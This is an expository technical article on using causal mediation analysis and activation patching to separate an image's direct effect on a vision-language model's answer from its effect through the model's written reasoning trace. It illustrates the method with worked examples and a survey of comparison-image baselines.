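# Causal mediation and activation patching for separating visual perception from reasoning in vision-language models

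## How a vision-language model answers a question about an image

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text and produces text. People use these models to read charts, describe photographs and answer questions about medical scans. A correct answer can come from the image, from text the model has just written, or from a guess about what is usually true, and you can't tell which from the answer alone. Causal mediation analysis, a statistical method, splits the effect of a cause into the parts that travel by different routes. Activation patching copies internal states from one run of a model into another. Researchers use both to find out how an answer depends on the image, and by what path.

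Most of what follows uses one example, in which an image shows six or seven coloured shapes and the question is how many green objects are in the lower left quadrant. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026), Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues asked questions like this of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A program drew the scenes, so the researchers knew the colour, shape and position of every object.

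### From pixels to image tokens

Most current vision-language models have three parts: an image encoder, a projector and a language model. Qwen3-VL, which Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) released with open weights, is typical. Its image encoder cuts the picture into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. The projector, a two-layer network, merges each 2 × 2 block of these vectors into one vector of the width that the language model uses. These merged vectors are the image tokens. The language model predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes it, the language model receives the image tokens in its input alongside the vectors that stand for words.

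In the test images of *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), one Qwen2-VL image token covers 28 × 28 pixels, and the whole image makes a 12 × 12 grid of tokens. Each object takes up a 2 × 2 block, so the language model receives a green circle as four vectors out of 144. *Finite Interaction Lens* (2026) describes one Qwen3-VL input with 218 positions, of which 196, or about nine tenths, are image tokens. The question comes after them.

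Designs vary in ways that affect interventions. Qwen3-VL also takes features from three intermediate levels of the encoder and adds them to the image positions at the first three layers of the language model, a scheme called DeepStack. Swapping only the input image tokens in such a model therefore leaves some information from the original image in place. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of models with a configurable cap of 70 to 1,120 image tokens. The 12-billion-parameter version has no image encoder. A single matrix multiplication maps raw 48 × 48 pixel patches into the language model, so all the processing needed to recognise a green circle, for example, happens there.

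Even an ordinary encoder mixes information across patches before the language model receives the image tokens, as *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) points out, so a token does not represent its patch alone. Deleting the tokens from the lower left quadrant may leave traces of that quadrant's contents in other tokens.

### Attention, hidden states and the KV cache

The language model processes its tokens through a stack of layers, often between 28 and 48 of them in the open models that researchers study. At every layer each token has a vector, its hidden state. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the update for token *i* at layer *l* as

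$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

A small network that works on each token separately produces *m*. The term *a* comes from attention, the only place where information moves between tokens. For each token, the layer computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights, and takes the weighted sum of the corresponding values. The model predicts the next word from the last token's hidden state at the top layer.

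Each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. Since the image comes before the question, the image tokens have the same hidden states whether the question is about green objects or yellow stars. The question's tokens and all later tokens can attend to the image tokens, so visual information can reach the answer by two pathways within a single forward pass. On the direct pathway, the final token attends to the image tokens. On the text-mediated pathway, the question's tokens first take in visual information from the image tokens, and the final token then gets it from the question's tokens.

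Because later tokens cannot alter earlier ones, the software computes each token's keys and values once and stores them in the KV cache. While the model writes its answer, new text can access the image tokens only through the cached entries at the image positions. A researcher can block access to these entries or replace them with entries from another picture.

Such an experiment needs a rule for which positions count as image positions. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) counts only the patch tokens between the opening and closing image markers. This rule is sensible, but it may miss image information held in the closing marker, which comes after the patch tokens and can draw on them. In *CASA*, Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025) build models that use the closing marker in this way, as a compressed record of a past video frame.

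### Reading the image through cross-attention

Böhle and colleagues built their models on an alternative design, in which the image never joins the sequence of tokens. Extra cross-attention layers let each text token attend to keys and values computed from the encoder's output. Meta's Llama 3 uses this design, with a cross-attention layer after every fourth ordinary attention layer (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). The design saves memory because the image adds nothing to the main KV cache. It also keeps the image vectors the same from layer to layer, while hidden states change. Inserting image tokens into the text is now the dominant approach, and most of the experiments concern models that use it.

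### The reasoning trace

When asked for only the number, the model answers almost at once. Many models can also write out intermediate steps first. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) represents the two cases as *a* = *M*(*I*, *p*, *q*) and *r*, *a* = *M*(*I*, *p*, *q*), where *I* is the image, *p* the instruction, *q* the question, *a* the answer and *r* the reasoning trace, often called a chain of thought. Gemma 4 has a thinking mode that produces such a trace before the reply.

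A trace for the example might read, "The lower left quadrant has a green circle, a yellow star and a green square, so the count is two." The model appends each word to the sequence as it produces it and stores the word's keys and values in the cache. Once "green circle" and "green square" are in the text, the model can count from those words without using the image again. Visual facts written in the trace are called verbalised evidence. They make the trace a mediator, which means it lies on the causal path from image to answer.

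Researchers often need to control that text. Teacher forcing does this by feeding the model a fixed text as if the model had produced it, so every run has the same words in context. Osaka and colleagues used it in a two-step version of the counting task. The first question asked which quadrant contained a unique object, such as the only yellow star, and the researchers supplied the correct reply, "lower left". This reply contains no colours that would help with the second question, which asked for the number of green objects in that quadrant.

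### Perception and reasoning

Here, perception means extracting facts from the image, and reasoning means deriving the answer from those facts. The boundary between them depends on which facts are extracted. For a question that asks how many objects are in the image, the facts could be the colour and position of each object. Perception then ends with a list of shapes, and the count is a small inference from that list. If the count is itself the extracted fact, answering the question involves only perception.

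Both choices occur in practice. Jin and colleagues sorted twelve kinds of task into the two categories, putting object counting under perception and spatial tasks under reasoning. The example question involves both counting and spatial relations. In one of their conditions, Osaka and colleagues gave the model a text listing every object's attributes but not the total, in effect treating counting as reasoning. Either choice is acceptable, but a claim that a model "fails at perception" means little unless the researcher specifies which facts perception is supposed to supply.

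Some evidence suggests that the distinction between perception and reasoning reflects a real difference. Jin and colleagues found that writing a trace lowered performance on counting by 4.8% on average and raised it on mathematical problems by 6.1%. But they classified over 80% of the errors in logical puzzles as incorrect reasoning over visual information, a category that covers both perception and reasoning. Models also need not divide the work the way people do. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) compared finding an object with judging the spatial relation between two objects, and found that largely different attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) carried the effects, even though both tasks could reasonably be classed as perception.

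### What accuracy leaves open

If the model correctly answers "two", it may have found the objects in the image, or it may have relied on the text prior, the answer it favours from the question and its stored knowledge alone. Models often rely on this prior. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four frontier models the questions from six visual benchmarks without the images, and the models kept on average 70–80% of their usual accuracy. This figure includes lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, so it overstates how much the models could work out from the text. But luck is unlikely to explain another result, in which a small text-only model trained on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark beat radiologists by more than 10% on average on held-out questions.

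How much the image helps depends heavily on the questions. Across the ten domains in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), access to the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points.

A model can also use the image to answer correctly without relying on the part the question asks about. On POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, Lan and colleagues found that models fell to near chance without the image, so they were using it. Yet when the researchers randomly removed 75% of the image tokens, accuracy in two of the models dropped by only about 3%. When they blacked out the object in question, Qwen3-VL-32B still answered "yes" 90% of the time, compared with 96% before. The rest of the scene was apparently enough to produce that answer, as when a kitchen makes a fork likely.

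Wrong answers are also hard to interpret, because the model may have misread the picture or combined the right facts badly. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) describes a probe, a small separate network trained to recover colour counts from Qwen3.5's visual representations. The most common colour according to those counts was correct for 83.3% of objects, while the model's own answers were correct for only 18.0%. The encoder had kept the colour information, so it would be wrong to conclude that the model could not see the colours.

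A probe can show that information is present in a representation even if the model never uses it. Finding out which information the model uses requires an intervention.

### Two runs and one difference

The basic experiment is to run the model on the example question, then run it again with one thing changed and everything else held fixed. If the answers differ, the change caused the difference.

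Researchers can change the picture, a hidden state, the links between tokens, or the words of the trace. In one experiment, Osaka and colleagues stopped the model partway through its reply and replaced the cached keys and values at the image positions with those from a second image, in which they had recoloured objects so that the correct count was different. They left the question and the words written so far unchanged. If the model had not yet written the colours down, it often went on to give the second image's count, which shows that it was still using the picture at that point.

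Holding everything else fixed takes some care. To check that swapping itself did no damage, the same group put an image's own cached entries back in place, and the model continued word for word as before. They also recoloured an object outside the quadrant and saw no clear loss of accuracy. Because a model that always picks its most probable next token can still produce different traces on different occasions, they made each comparison within one batch of runs.

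### Where the method came from

The problem of separating direct from indirect effects is older than neural networks. A drug may act on a disease and also cause headaches, for which patients take aspirin, which affects the disease too. The direct effect is the part of the result due to the drug itself. Robins and Greenland proposed a definition of this "pure direct effect" in 1992, as *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) recounts. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), which first appeared in 2001, renamed it the natural direct effect and gave a matching definition for the indirect route. Both definitions are hard to apply in practice because they require knowing how the same patient would have fared, and how much aspirin that patient would have taken, both with the drug and without it.

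A language model does not have this difficulty, because anyone can run it twice on the same input. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues made this point in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), when they applied the method to language models. Given the words "The nurse said that", the model assigned a probability of 22.4% to "she" and 3.1% to "he". They then changed "nurse" to "man", traced the shift through individual neurons and attention heads, and found that a small part of the network carried much of the effect.

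Meng and colleagues developed the idea into causal tracing, which runs the model three times. The first run is normal. The second adds random noise to the subject of a sentence, such as the Space Needle, which makes the model worse at predicting a fact about it. The third adds the same noise but restores one hidden state from the first run. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability GPT-2 XL gave the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single well-chosen state raised it by 8.7 points.

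Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) extended causal tracing to images in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*. They studied BLIP, which reads the image through cross-attention and returns one-word answers. They added noise to the image's vectors, restored states one at a time, and found that almost only the last layers mattered. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) replaced the noise with a second natural image that differed in one property, such as a goat instead of a puppy, and found that BLIP's middle layers mattered too. They ran the same tests on LLaVA, which, like most current models, inserts image tokens into the text. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) applied the method to five current models, including Qwen3-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision, and had to write a separate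 adapter for each way of bringing in the image.

### Why most results concern open-weight models

Copying a hidden state or blocking an attention link requires access to the model's parameters and the code that runs them. Forcing a model through a fixed trace requires less access, but the researcher must still control the exact text from which the model continues. A commercial service may only let users send a prompt and read the reply. Asadi and colleagues could still test GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 by withholding the image. This shows whether the image affects the answer, but not how information from the image reaches the answer.

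The detailed findings come mostly from the open models Qwen, InternVL, LLaVA and their relatives, which do not all work alike. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traced the core of the processing to early and middle layers in LLaVA and to middle and late layers in InternVL. Because open models vary this much, a result from one of them is at best weak evidence about a closed model.

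## Defining the quantity to estimate

A model's count can depend on the image directly and on the reasoning trace the model has just written. Statisticians define these two contributions in several ways. For the same model and question, two reasonable definitions can give estimates of the share that comes directly from the image that differ by a factor of two, so a researcher should choose a definition before running any experiments.

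### Four runs of one question

In this example, the image $v$ shows a green circle, a yellow star and a green square in the lower left quadrant. The comparison image $v^*$ is the same scene with the green square recoloured yellow, which lowers the correct count of green objects from two to one. $R(v)$ is the trace the model writes when it receives $v$, and $Y(v, r)$ is a score for the answer when the image is $v$ and the trace is $r$. Here the score is the probability the model gives to "two". Researchers also use accuracy, or the gap in log-probability between two candidate answers.

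In an ordinary run the trace belongs to the image, which gives $Y(v, R(v))$ or $Y(v^*, R(v^*))$. Teacher forcing makes two mixed runs possible as well. In $Y(v, R(v^*))$ the model has the real image but a trace that mentions a yellow square. In $Y(v^*, R(v))$ it has the recoloured image and a trace that mentions a green one. Here are some invented values for all four:

| | Trace written for $v$ | Trace written for $v^*$ |
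|---|---|---|
| Real image $v$ | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Comparison image $v^*$ | 0.80 | 0.20 |

If the model samples its words at random, the trace varies from run to run and each entry is an average over traces.

Medicine has no equivalent of the mixed runs. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that even a crossover trial, in which each patient gets the treatment and the control one after the other, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. Such a trial randomises the treatment but not the mediator. Studies of people therefore usually assume that nothing unmeasured influences both the mediator and the outcome. Ohnishi and Li (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation*, point out that data cannot verify this assumption. Estimates from a model also depend on conditions, though different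 ones.

### The effects and how they add up

The total effect changes the image and lets the model write whatever trace follows:

$$TE = Y(v, R(v)) - Y(v^*, R(v^*)) = 0.90 - 0.20 = 0.70$$

The natural direct effect changes the image but keeps the trace that the model would have written for the comparison image:

$$NDE = Y(v, R(v^*)) - Y(v^*, R(v^*)) = 0.40 - 0.20 = 0.20$$

The natural indirect effect keeps the comparison image and changes only the trace:

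$$NIE = Y(v^*, R(v)) - Y(v^*, R(v^*)) = 0.80 - 0.20 = 0.60$$

The two natural effects sum to 0.80, which is more than the total effect of 0.70. Pearl proved that, in general, the total effect equals the natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change, from $v$ to $v^*$. In the reverse change, the real image stays in place while the trace goes from $R(v)$ to $R(v^*)$, and the score falls from 0.90 to 0.40. The total effect is therefore 0.20 − (−0.50) = 0.70. In a linear model, reversing a change only flips the sign of its effect, so the two natural effects sum to the total effect, but this is not guaranteed in a neural network.

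This leaves two exact ways to split the total. One pairs the natural direct effect with the total indirect effect, $Y(v, R(v)) - Y(v, R(v^*))$, which changes the trace while the real image is present. The other pairs the natural indirect effect with the total direct effect, $Y(v, R(v)) - Y(v^*, R(v))$, which changes the image while the real image's trace is present:

$$0.70 = \underbrace{0.20}_{NDE} + \underbrace{0.50}_{TIE} = \underbrace{0.10}_{TDE} + \underbrace{0.60}_{NIE}$$

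The direct share is 29% by one split and 14% by the other. The difference is a single interaction term:

$$Y(v, R(v)) - Y(v^*, R(v)) - Y(v, R(v^*)) + Y(v^*, R(v^*)) = -0.10$$

*Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes a scheme by the statistician Tyler VanderWeele that keeps this term separate, as the "mediated interaction". Otherwise, the term has to be counted in either the direct or the indirect part, and that part shrinks by 0.10.

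The term is negative because the image and the trace are partly redundant. Having the right image adds only 0.10 once the trace lists a green circle and a green square, compared with 0.20 when the trace gives the wrong colour. Neither split is more correct. The total direct effect is the loss from switching the image after the model has finished its trace, and the natural direct effect is the gain from having the right image when the trace does not reflect it. But if a paper reports a "direct share" without a formula, readers can't tell whether the share is 14% or 29%. Reporting all four scores avoids this problem.

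The direct shares also depend on the scale. If you convert the same four probabilities to log-odds, the shares become 27% and 23%. Much of the disagreement in this example therefore comes from measuring in probabilities, where a score that is already 0.80 has little room to rise.

Interactions can also be positive. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, imagines a training programme that raises an exam's pass rate by 46 percentage points, partly by getting students to do more homework. The natural direct effect is 32 points and the natural indirect effect is only 3.5, so more than 10 points require both the programme and the extra homework. Preventing the programme from changing homework would remove 30.4% of the gain, but the extra homework without the programme would produce less than 8% of it. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* gives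 the extreme case of a drug that works only in combination with a protein it activates. The drug has a nonzero total effect even though its direct and indirect effects are both zero. A trace can work in a similar way. If it contains only "the star is in the lower left", it gives no colours, so it helps only if the model can still get them from the image.

The name a paper gives an effect doesn't reliably show which version it has used. Chen and Lin (2025), in *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect*, define the natural indirect effect with the exposure present in both terms. This makes it 0.50 rather than 0.60 in the example, and the parts always sum to the total. Pearl objects that such an indirect effect corresponds to the opposite direction of change from the total and direct effects, which makes them hard to compare. Zheng,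 Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CausalPrune*, a method for discarding image tokens to save computation, define both natural effects from the comparison value and state that they sum to the total. This is true only without interaction, and in the example their sum would overstate the total by 0.10.

Both versions of the indirect effect pass a basic check that Chen and Lin apply to such measures. The check requires the indirect effect to be zero if, in every case, either the image does not alter the trace or the trace does not alter the answer.

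### Fixing the trace at a chosen text

The controlled direct effect holds the trace at any text $r$ the researcher likes:

$$CDE(r) = Y(v, r) - Y(v^*, r)$$

The text could be an empty trace, a neutral sentence, or a human-written description. For a single question and fixed traces, the natural direct effect is the controlled effect at $R(v^*)$, and the total direct effect is the controlled effect at $R(v)$.

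The choice of which text to hold fixed can change the conclusion. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because without treatment this patient takes no aspirin. If aspirin is fixed at a normal dose, the controlled direct effect is not zero. When a vision-language model's trace is empty, the model has to get every fact from the image, so the controlled effect measured this way will probably be larger than the image's effect with a full trace. An experiment without a trace is therefore weak evidence about how much a model uses the image while it reasons.

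There is no controlled indirect effect, because holding the trace constant blocks the route through the trace, and the direct route has no variable that the researcher could hold constant instead. Pearl addressed this by letting the effect travel along chosen links while every other link carries the value it would have had under the comparison condition. He called the result a path-specific effect, and the natural direct and indirect effects are special cases of it. Attention knockout is similar, but it deletes a link instead of giving it the comparison value.

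### Route, source and ability

Discussions of whether a model "really looks" often merge three separate questions:

- **Route:** did the evidence reach the answer from the image tokens or from written text?
- **Source:** did it come from this image or from the text prior?
- **Ability:** if the answer is wrong, did perception fail or inference?

Suppose the trace lists a green circle and a green square, and the model derives "two" from those words. The route is text and the source is the image. If the trace had instead contained "quadrants like this usually hold two green objects", the route would still be text, but the source would be the model's prior. The model would presumably write that sentence for either image, in which case it adds nothing to the indirect effect.

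So a large indirect effect through the trace does not mean that the model reasons instead of using vision. In the example, with the wrong image in place, the trace from the real image raises the probability of "two" by 0.60, from 0.20 to 0.80. The two traces differ only because the images differed. The word "green" next to "square" is verbalised evidence that the model got from the picture at an earlier step, so the increase is, if anything, a sign that vision mattered.

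An indirect effect through the reasoning trace does not show that the model counted. A trace that ends "so the count is two" contains the visual facts, the inference and the answer, and the model may copy the trace's last word. Separating these requires editing the trace. A direct effect does not isolate perception either, since the layers that take in visual information while producing the answer may also do some of the inference.

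A large indirect effect does not show whether perception or inference failed. Suppose the model answers "three". If its trace calls the yellow star green, perception failed, although the error reached the answer through text. If the trace lists all three objects correctly, inference failed. Both traces depend on the image, and both could produce a large indirect effect.

The total effect also does not measure the text prior, which is present in both runs and largely cancels in the subtraction. The remaining 0.20 does not measure the prior either. The comparison image contains one green object, which is evidence against "two", so the prior alone might favour "two" more strongly.

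### Subtracting the text prior

A researcher has to vary the question to treat the prior as a cause. Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020) took this approach in *Counterfactual VQA*, using the visual question answering models of the time, which chose from a fixed list of answers. They wanted to remove language bias from the models' answers. On an early benchmark, for example, always answering "tennis" was correct for about 40% of sports questions, and always answering "yes" was correct for nearly 90% of questions beginning "Do you see a".

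Their network has three branches. One receives the question $q$, another the image $v$, and the last combines both into what they call multimodal knowledge, $k$. A fusion function merges the branch scores into $Z(q, v, k)$, and an asterisk means that a branch receives nothing. The language bias is then the natural direct effect of the question:

$$NDE = Z(q, v^*, k^*) - Z(q^*, v^*, k^*)$$

Subtracting it from the total effect leaves a total indirect effect, and the model picks the answer for which this is largest:

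$$TIE = Z(q, v, k) - Z(q, v^*, k^*)$$

The selected answer is therefore the one whose score the image raises most, and a high score from the question alone no longer helps. Here the direct effect is that of the question, and the aim is to remove it, whereas in experiments on traces the direct effect is that of the image.

Niu and colleagues tested the method on VQA-CP v2, a benchmark whose answer frequencies differ between training and test. With one base model, accuracy rose from 38.46% to 55.05%. The same network scored 48.27% when they trained all the branches but used only the combined one at test time, so subtracting the bias accounted for just under 7 points of the gain. Most of those points came from yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 74.60% to 90.61%, while accuracy on number questions rose only from 20.96% to 21.50%.

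The choice between the two indirect effects affected accuracy. An earlier method, RUBi, trained a question-only branch and discarded it at test time, which amounts to ranking answers by the natural indirect effect. When Niu and colleagues ranked them by the total indirect effect instead, RUBi's accuracy rose from 47.11% to 54.69%. They attribute the gain to the total indirect effect keeping the question in both terms, which preserves useful context, such as that a "what colour" question should be answered with a colour.

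The results also depended on what a branch outputs when it receives no input. Niu and colleagues gave every answer the same score in that case. When they used the answer frequencies of the training set instead, accuracy fell from 55.05% to 38.06%, slightly below the base model.

These results do not carry over directly to current models. Niu and colleagues designed the causal graph into their network, so they knew which branch held the prior. A modern vision-language model has no question-only branch, and the nearest substitute is to run it without the image. VQA-CP also favors any method that discounts answer patterns in the training set. On VQA v2, an ordinary benchmark, the same base model lost about 2 points, though another lost none. Language bias persists in newer models. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *When Words Speak Louder than Images* that explanations of this bias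 still conflict, and they try to trace it through four stages of inference.

### Choosing the mediator

"Direct" means "not through the chosen mediator", so a model has a separate direct effect for each choice of mediator. If the mediator is the trace, the direct effect covers all of the image's influence inside the network while the model produces the answer, including both the direct pathway and the text-mediated pathway through the question's tokens. If the mediator is the hidden states of the question's tokens, the text-mediated pathway counts as indirect. If the mediator is every hidden state at one middle layer, all the visual information in that forward pass goes through it, so the direct effect is zero by construction and is not evidence about the model.

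Even "the trace" can refer to different mediators, depending on how the image is swapped. Replay feeds the old words back in and recomputes their hidden states with the new image, so the mediator is the words alone. A KV swap after the trace replaces only the cache entries at the image positions. The cached states of the question and the trace still hold any information they took from the old image, so they are part of the mediator too. The KV swap may therefore give a smaller estimate of the direct effect than replay, even with the same model and words.

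In activation patching, the mediator is whatever state the researcher copies. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) identifies the result as the patched component's natural indirect effect. This is right if the state is copied from the real-image run into the comparison run. Copying in the other direction gives the total indirect effect with its sign reversed. If other components hold the same information, copying in this second direction will show a smaller effect (0.50 rather than 0.60 in the example).

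In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, the mediators are individual components, and the comparison image is the same photograph with the object painted out. A handful of attention heads mediated nearly all of the effect. Many components had a negative mediated fraction, especially in InternVL, perhaps because a state patched in from one image did not fit with the rest of the computation on the other. Because the fractions can be negative, they cannot be read as shares of the total effect.

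An early mediation study of bias shows how much the mediator's size matters. In *Images Speak Louder than Words*, Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied GLIP, a model that finds objects in an image from a list of category names. They calculated a bias score by comparing how often GLIP wrongly reported each type of object in pictures of men and women, then adding up the gaps. The score was 1.434 on the MSCOCO photo collection. Masking the people in the images lowered it by 32.57%, and replacing "man" or "woman" with "person" in the text lowered it by 15.48%. On another collection, the reductions were 12.98% and 5.64%.

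These are total effects. To find the indirect ones, Weng and colleagues used the attention heads of the image encoder as the mediator, starting with the shallowest layer and adding deeper ones. As they added layers, the indirect effect grew and the direct effect shrank, though the model stayed the same. The encoder's heads eventually accounted for about 53% of the masking effect on MSCOCO, and the heads of the fusion module, which comes after the encoder, for about 56%. These sum to more than 100% because much of the same information passes through both modules. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* explains that with two mediators in sequence, the indirect effect through one of them alone has eight versions.

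Weng and colleagues also found that intervening on image and text together reduced bias by less than the sum of the separate reductions, so here too image and text were partly redundant. Their conclusion that images contribute more bias than text is less well supported, because masking a person removes clothing and posture as well as gender, while the text intervention changes at most a word or two in a bare list of categories. Random halves of the men's pictures also differed by 0.278, so some of the original score was noise.

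Models that can crop and enlarge parts of an image offer another mediator. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, separated the effect of the returned crop from the effect of requesting one. They measured the gap in probability between the correct option and the most probable wrong one, before and after each request. Then they kept the text and the request the same but returned a crop from elsewhere in the image. In DeepEyes, the gap grew by 0.412 with the real crop and by 0.359 with the wrong one, so the content of the crop added only about 0.05. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the gap grew by 0.200 and 0.001, so nearly all of the gain came from the content.

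Wang and colleagues also replaced every crop during a run and let the model respond. Accuracy in another model, Mini-o3, fell from 87.8% to 23.6%, although a single crop's content had added only 0.063 to the probability gap on average. These results are on different scales and also measure different quantities. The replacement experiment measures a total effect, which includes the model's response to the bad crops. Mini-o3 often detected the mismatch and made another request, and it reached the request limit in 84.8% of runs. Forcing an answer at that point recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

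### Matching interventions to quantities

In the table, the trace is the mediator unless the row names another, and the values come from the invented example.

| Intervention | Quantity it approximates | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Change the image and let the model write a new trace | Total effect | 0.70 |
| Replay the real image's trace with the comparison image, and compare with the ordinary real-image run | Total direct effect | 0.10 |
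| The same replay, compared with the ordinary comparison-image run | Natural indirect effect | 0.60 |
| Replay the comparison image's trace with the real image, and compare with the ordinary comparison-image run | Natural direct effect | 0.20 |
| The same replay, compared with the ordinary real-image run | Total indirect effect | 0.50 |
| Force one chosen text, or an empty trace, with both images | Controlled direct effect at that text | Depends on the text |
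| KV swap after the trace is complete | Total direct effect, with the cached states of the question and trace as part of the mediator | At most partly comparable with 0.10 |
| KV swap partway through the trace, after which the model writes on | Total effect of the image from that point onward | Depends on the point |
| Attention knockout from answer tokens to image tokens | Contribution of the direct pathway; close to a path-specific effect, but with the link deleted | Not defined by the four scores |
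| Patch a hidden state from the real-image run into the comparison run | Natural indirect effect through that state | Depends on the state |
| Patch a hidden state from the comparison run into the real-image run | Total indirect effect through that state, with the sign reversed | Depends on the state |
| Edit the trace while the image stays fixed | Effect of the text on the answer; an indirect effect of the image only if the edit matches what another image would have produced | Depends on the edit |

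## Choosing the comparison image

Every effect in the previous section contrasts the real image $v$ with a comparison image $v^*$. In the example, $v^*$ was the same scene with the green square recoloured yellow. Using a black image instead would leave the formulas unchanged but measure a different effect. Published experiments use seven main kinds of comparison image.

| Comparison | What it removes | What it adds | Question it suits |
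|---|---|---|---|
| No image | All visual input, including the image tokens | A question about a picture that isn't there | Does the answer depend on having any image? |
| Black, white or grey image | All the picture's content | A picture of a blank surface | Does the answer depend on the picture having content? |
| Random pixels | Some or all of the content, depending on strength | A texture unlike any photograph | How much damage can the answer survive? |
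| Noise added to image tokens | Some or all of the information in the tokens | Vectors the encoder would not produce | Which internal states can restore the answer? |
| Average activations | Whatever is specific to an image or region | A generic signal that may match no real picture | Does the answer depend on this region? |
| Different natural image | This picture's content | Another picture's content | Does the answer depend on which picture it is? |
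| Minimally edited image | One fact | A contrary fact, and any flaws from editing | Does the answer depend on that fact? |

### The whole picture or one fact

Removing the image measures how much the answer depends on having an image at all, while a minimal edit measures how much it depends on one fact. To see how these are related, let $f$ be the fact that the square is green, $f'$ the fact that it is yellow, and $b$ everything else in the scene. If $Y$ is the probability of "two" when the model writes its own trace, then

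$$Y(f,b) - Y(\varnothing) = \big[Y(f,b) - Y(f',b)\big] + \big[Y(f',b) - Y(\varnothing)\big]$$

The left-hand side is the effect of removing the image. The first bracket is the effect of the square's colour. The second is the effect of having the edited image rather than none, which includes the effects of the other shapes, the look of the scene and the mere presence of a picture.

In the invented example, the model gives "two" a probability of 0.90 with the real image and 0.20 with the edited one. Suppose it gives 0.30 with no image. The effect is then 0.60 for removing the image and 0.70 for editing it. The edit has the larger effect because a yellow square is evidence against "two" and a missing image is not. Removing the image can also have the larger effect. If a model guesses the count from how crowded the scene looks, removing the image will change its answer, but recolouring the square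 will not.

### No image and blank images

Taking the image away also changes the prompt, and models differ in how they handle questions about a missing image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) kept yes-or-no questions about X-rays fixed while changing the image. With no X-ray, Gemma-4-26B declined every question about whether a finding was present, while Qwen3-VL-32B continued to answer and kept 64.3% of its correct answers. Gemma's loss of accuracy mostly reflects how it handles missing images, so the loss is weak evidence about how Gemma uses X-rays.

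Refusals can easily look like visual dependence. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control* (De Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues, 2026) tested models as controllers for a simulated car and drone. For one model, 54 of 144 replies to plain grey frames contained no readable action, compared with 1 of 144 replies to real camera frames. These refusals made the grey frame seem to have a strong effect, though it made no difference among the readable replies. Refusals are therefore worth counting separately from changed answers.

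A blank image keeps the image tokens in place, but the model may treat it as a scene. In *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025), a model had to judge whether a sentence fitted an image. Given an entirely black image, the model described two people in basketball jerseys, apparently based on the sentence. Lan and colleagues asked models for open-ended descriptions and found that 95.5% of Qwen3-VL-8B's descriptions of a black image contained at least one invented object, compared with 32.8% for real images. For InternVL3-8B, the rate on black images was zero.

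The shade of a blank image seems to matter little. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, the standard Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 72.6% of questions when the image was black, 73.2% when it was white and 74.6% when it was grey, and these differences are within sampling error. The choice between a blank image and no image matters more. *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025) compared several baselines on a task about possessive words. GPT-4o scored 70.3% with no image, 63.3% with an empty image and 26.6% with an unrelated one. Llama-4-Scout's scores ran in the opposite order, at 39.1%, 42.2% and 48.4%. Ovis2-8B scored 48.4% with no image and zero with an empty one. A paper that reports performance "without visual input" should state which baseline it used.

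### Noisy and partly hidden images

Lan and colleagues degraded images in two ways on 300 questions from POPE, the object-presence benchmark. They blacked out half or three quarters of the picture, or they mixed the picture $I$ with random pixels $N$:

$$I' = (1-p)\,I + p\,N$$

Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy fell from 96% to 81% when three quarters of the picture was black, and to 60% with 75% noise. It fell to 50% in a condition labelled "no image", and six other models did about as badly. This condition in fact used a fully black picture, because some of the models require an image.

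Lan and colleagues repeated the test with "unknown" as a third option, and four of the seven models answered "no" to every question about the black picture. Half the correct answers in the set are "no", so a constant "no" scores 50%. A reader who saw only the 50% accuracy could easily mistake this preference for guessing.

The "unknown" option tested whether models would indicate when they could not tell, and mostly they did not. LLaVA-1.5-7B never chose "unknown" in any condition. But at 75% noise, Qwen3-VL-32B chose it for 81% of questions and Gemma-3-12B for 78%, while neither chose it on the fully black picture. These two models seem to treat noise as an unreadable picture and black as a readable picture without the object in it, so using a black picture is a different intervention from adding noise, rather than a stronger version of it.

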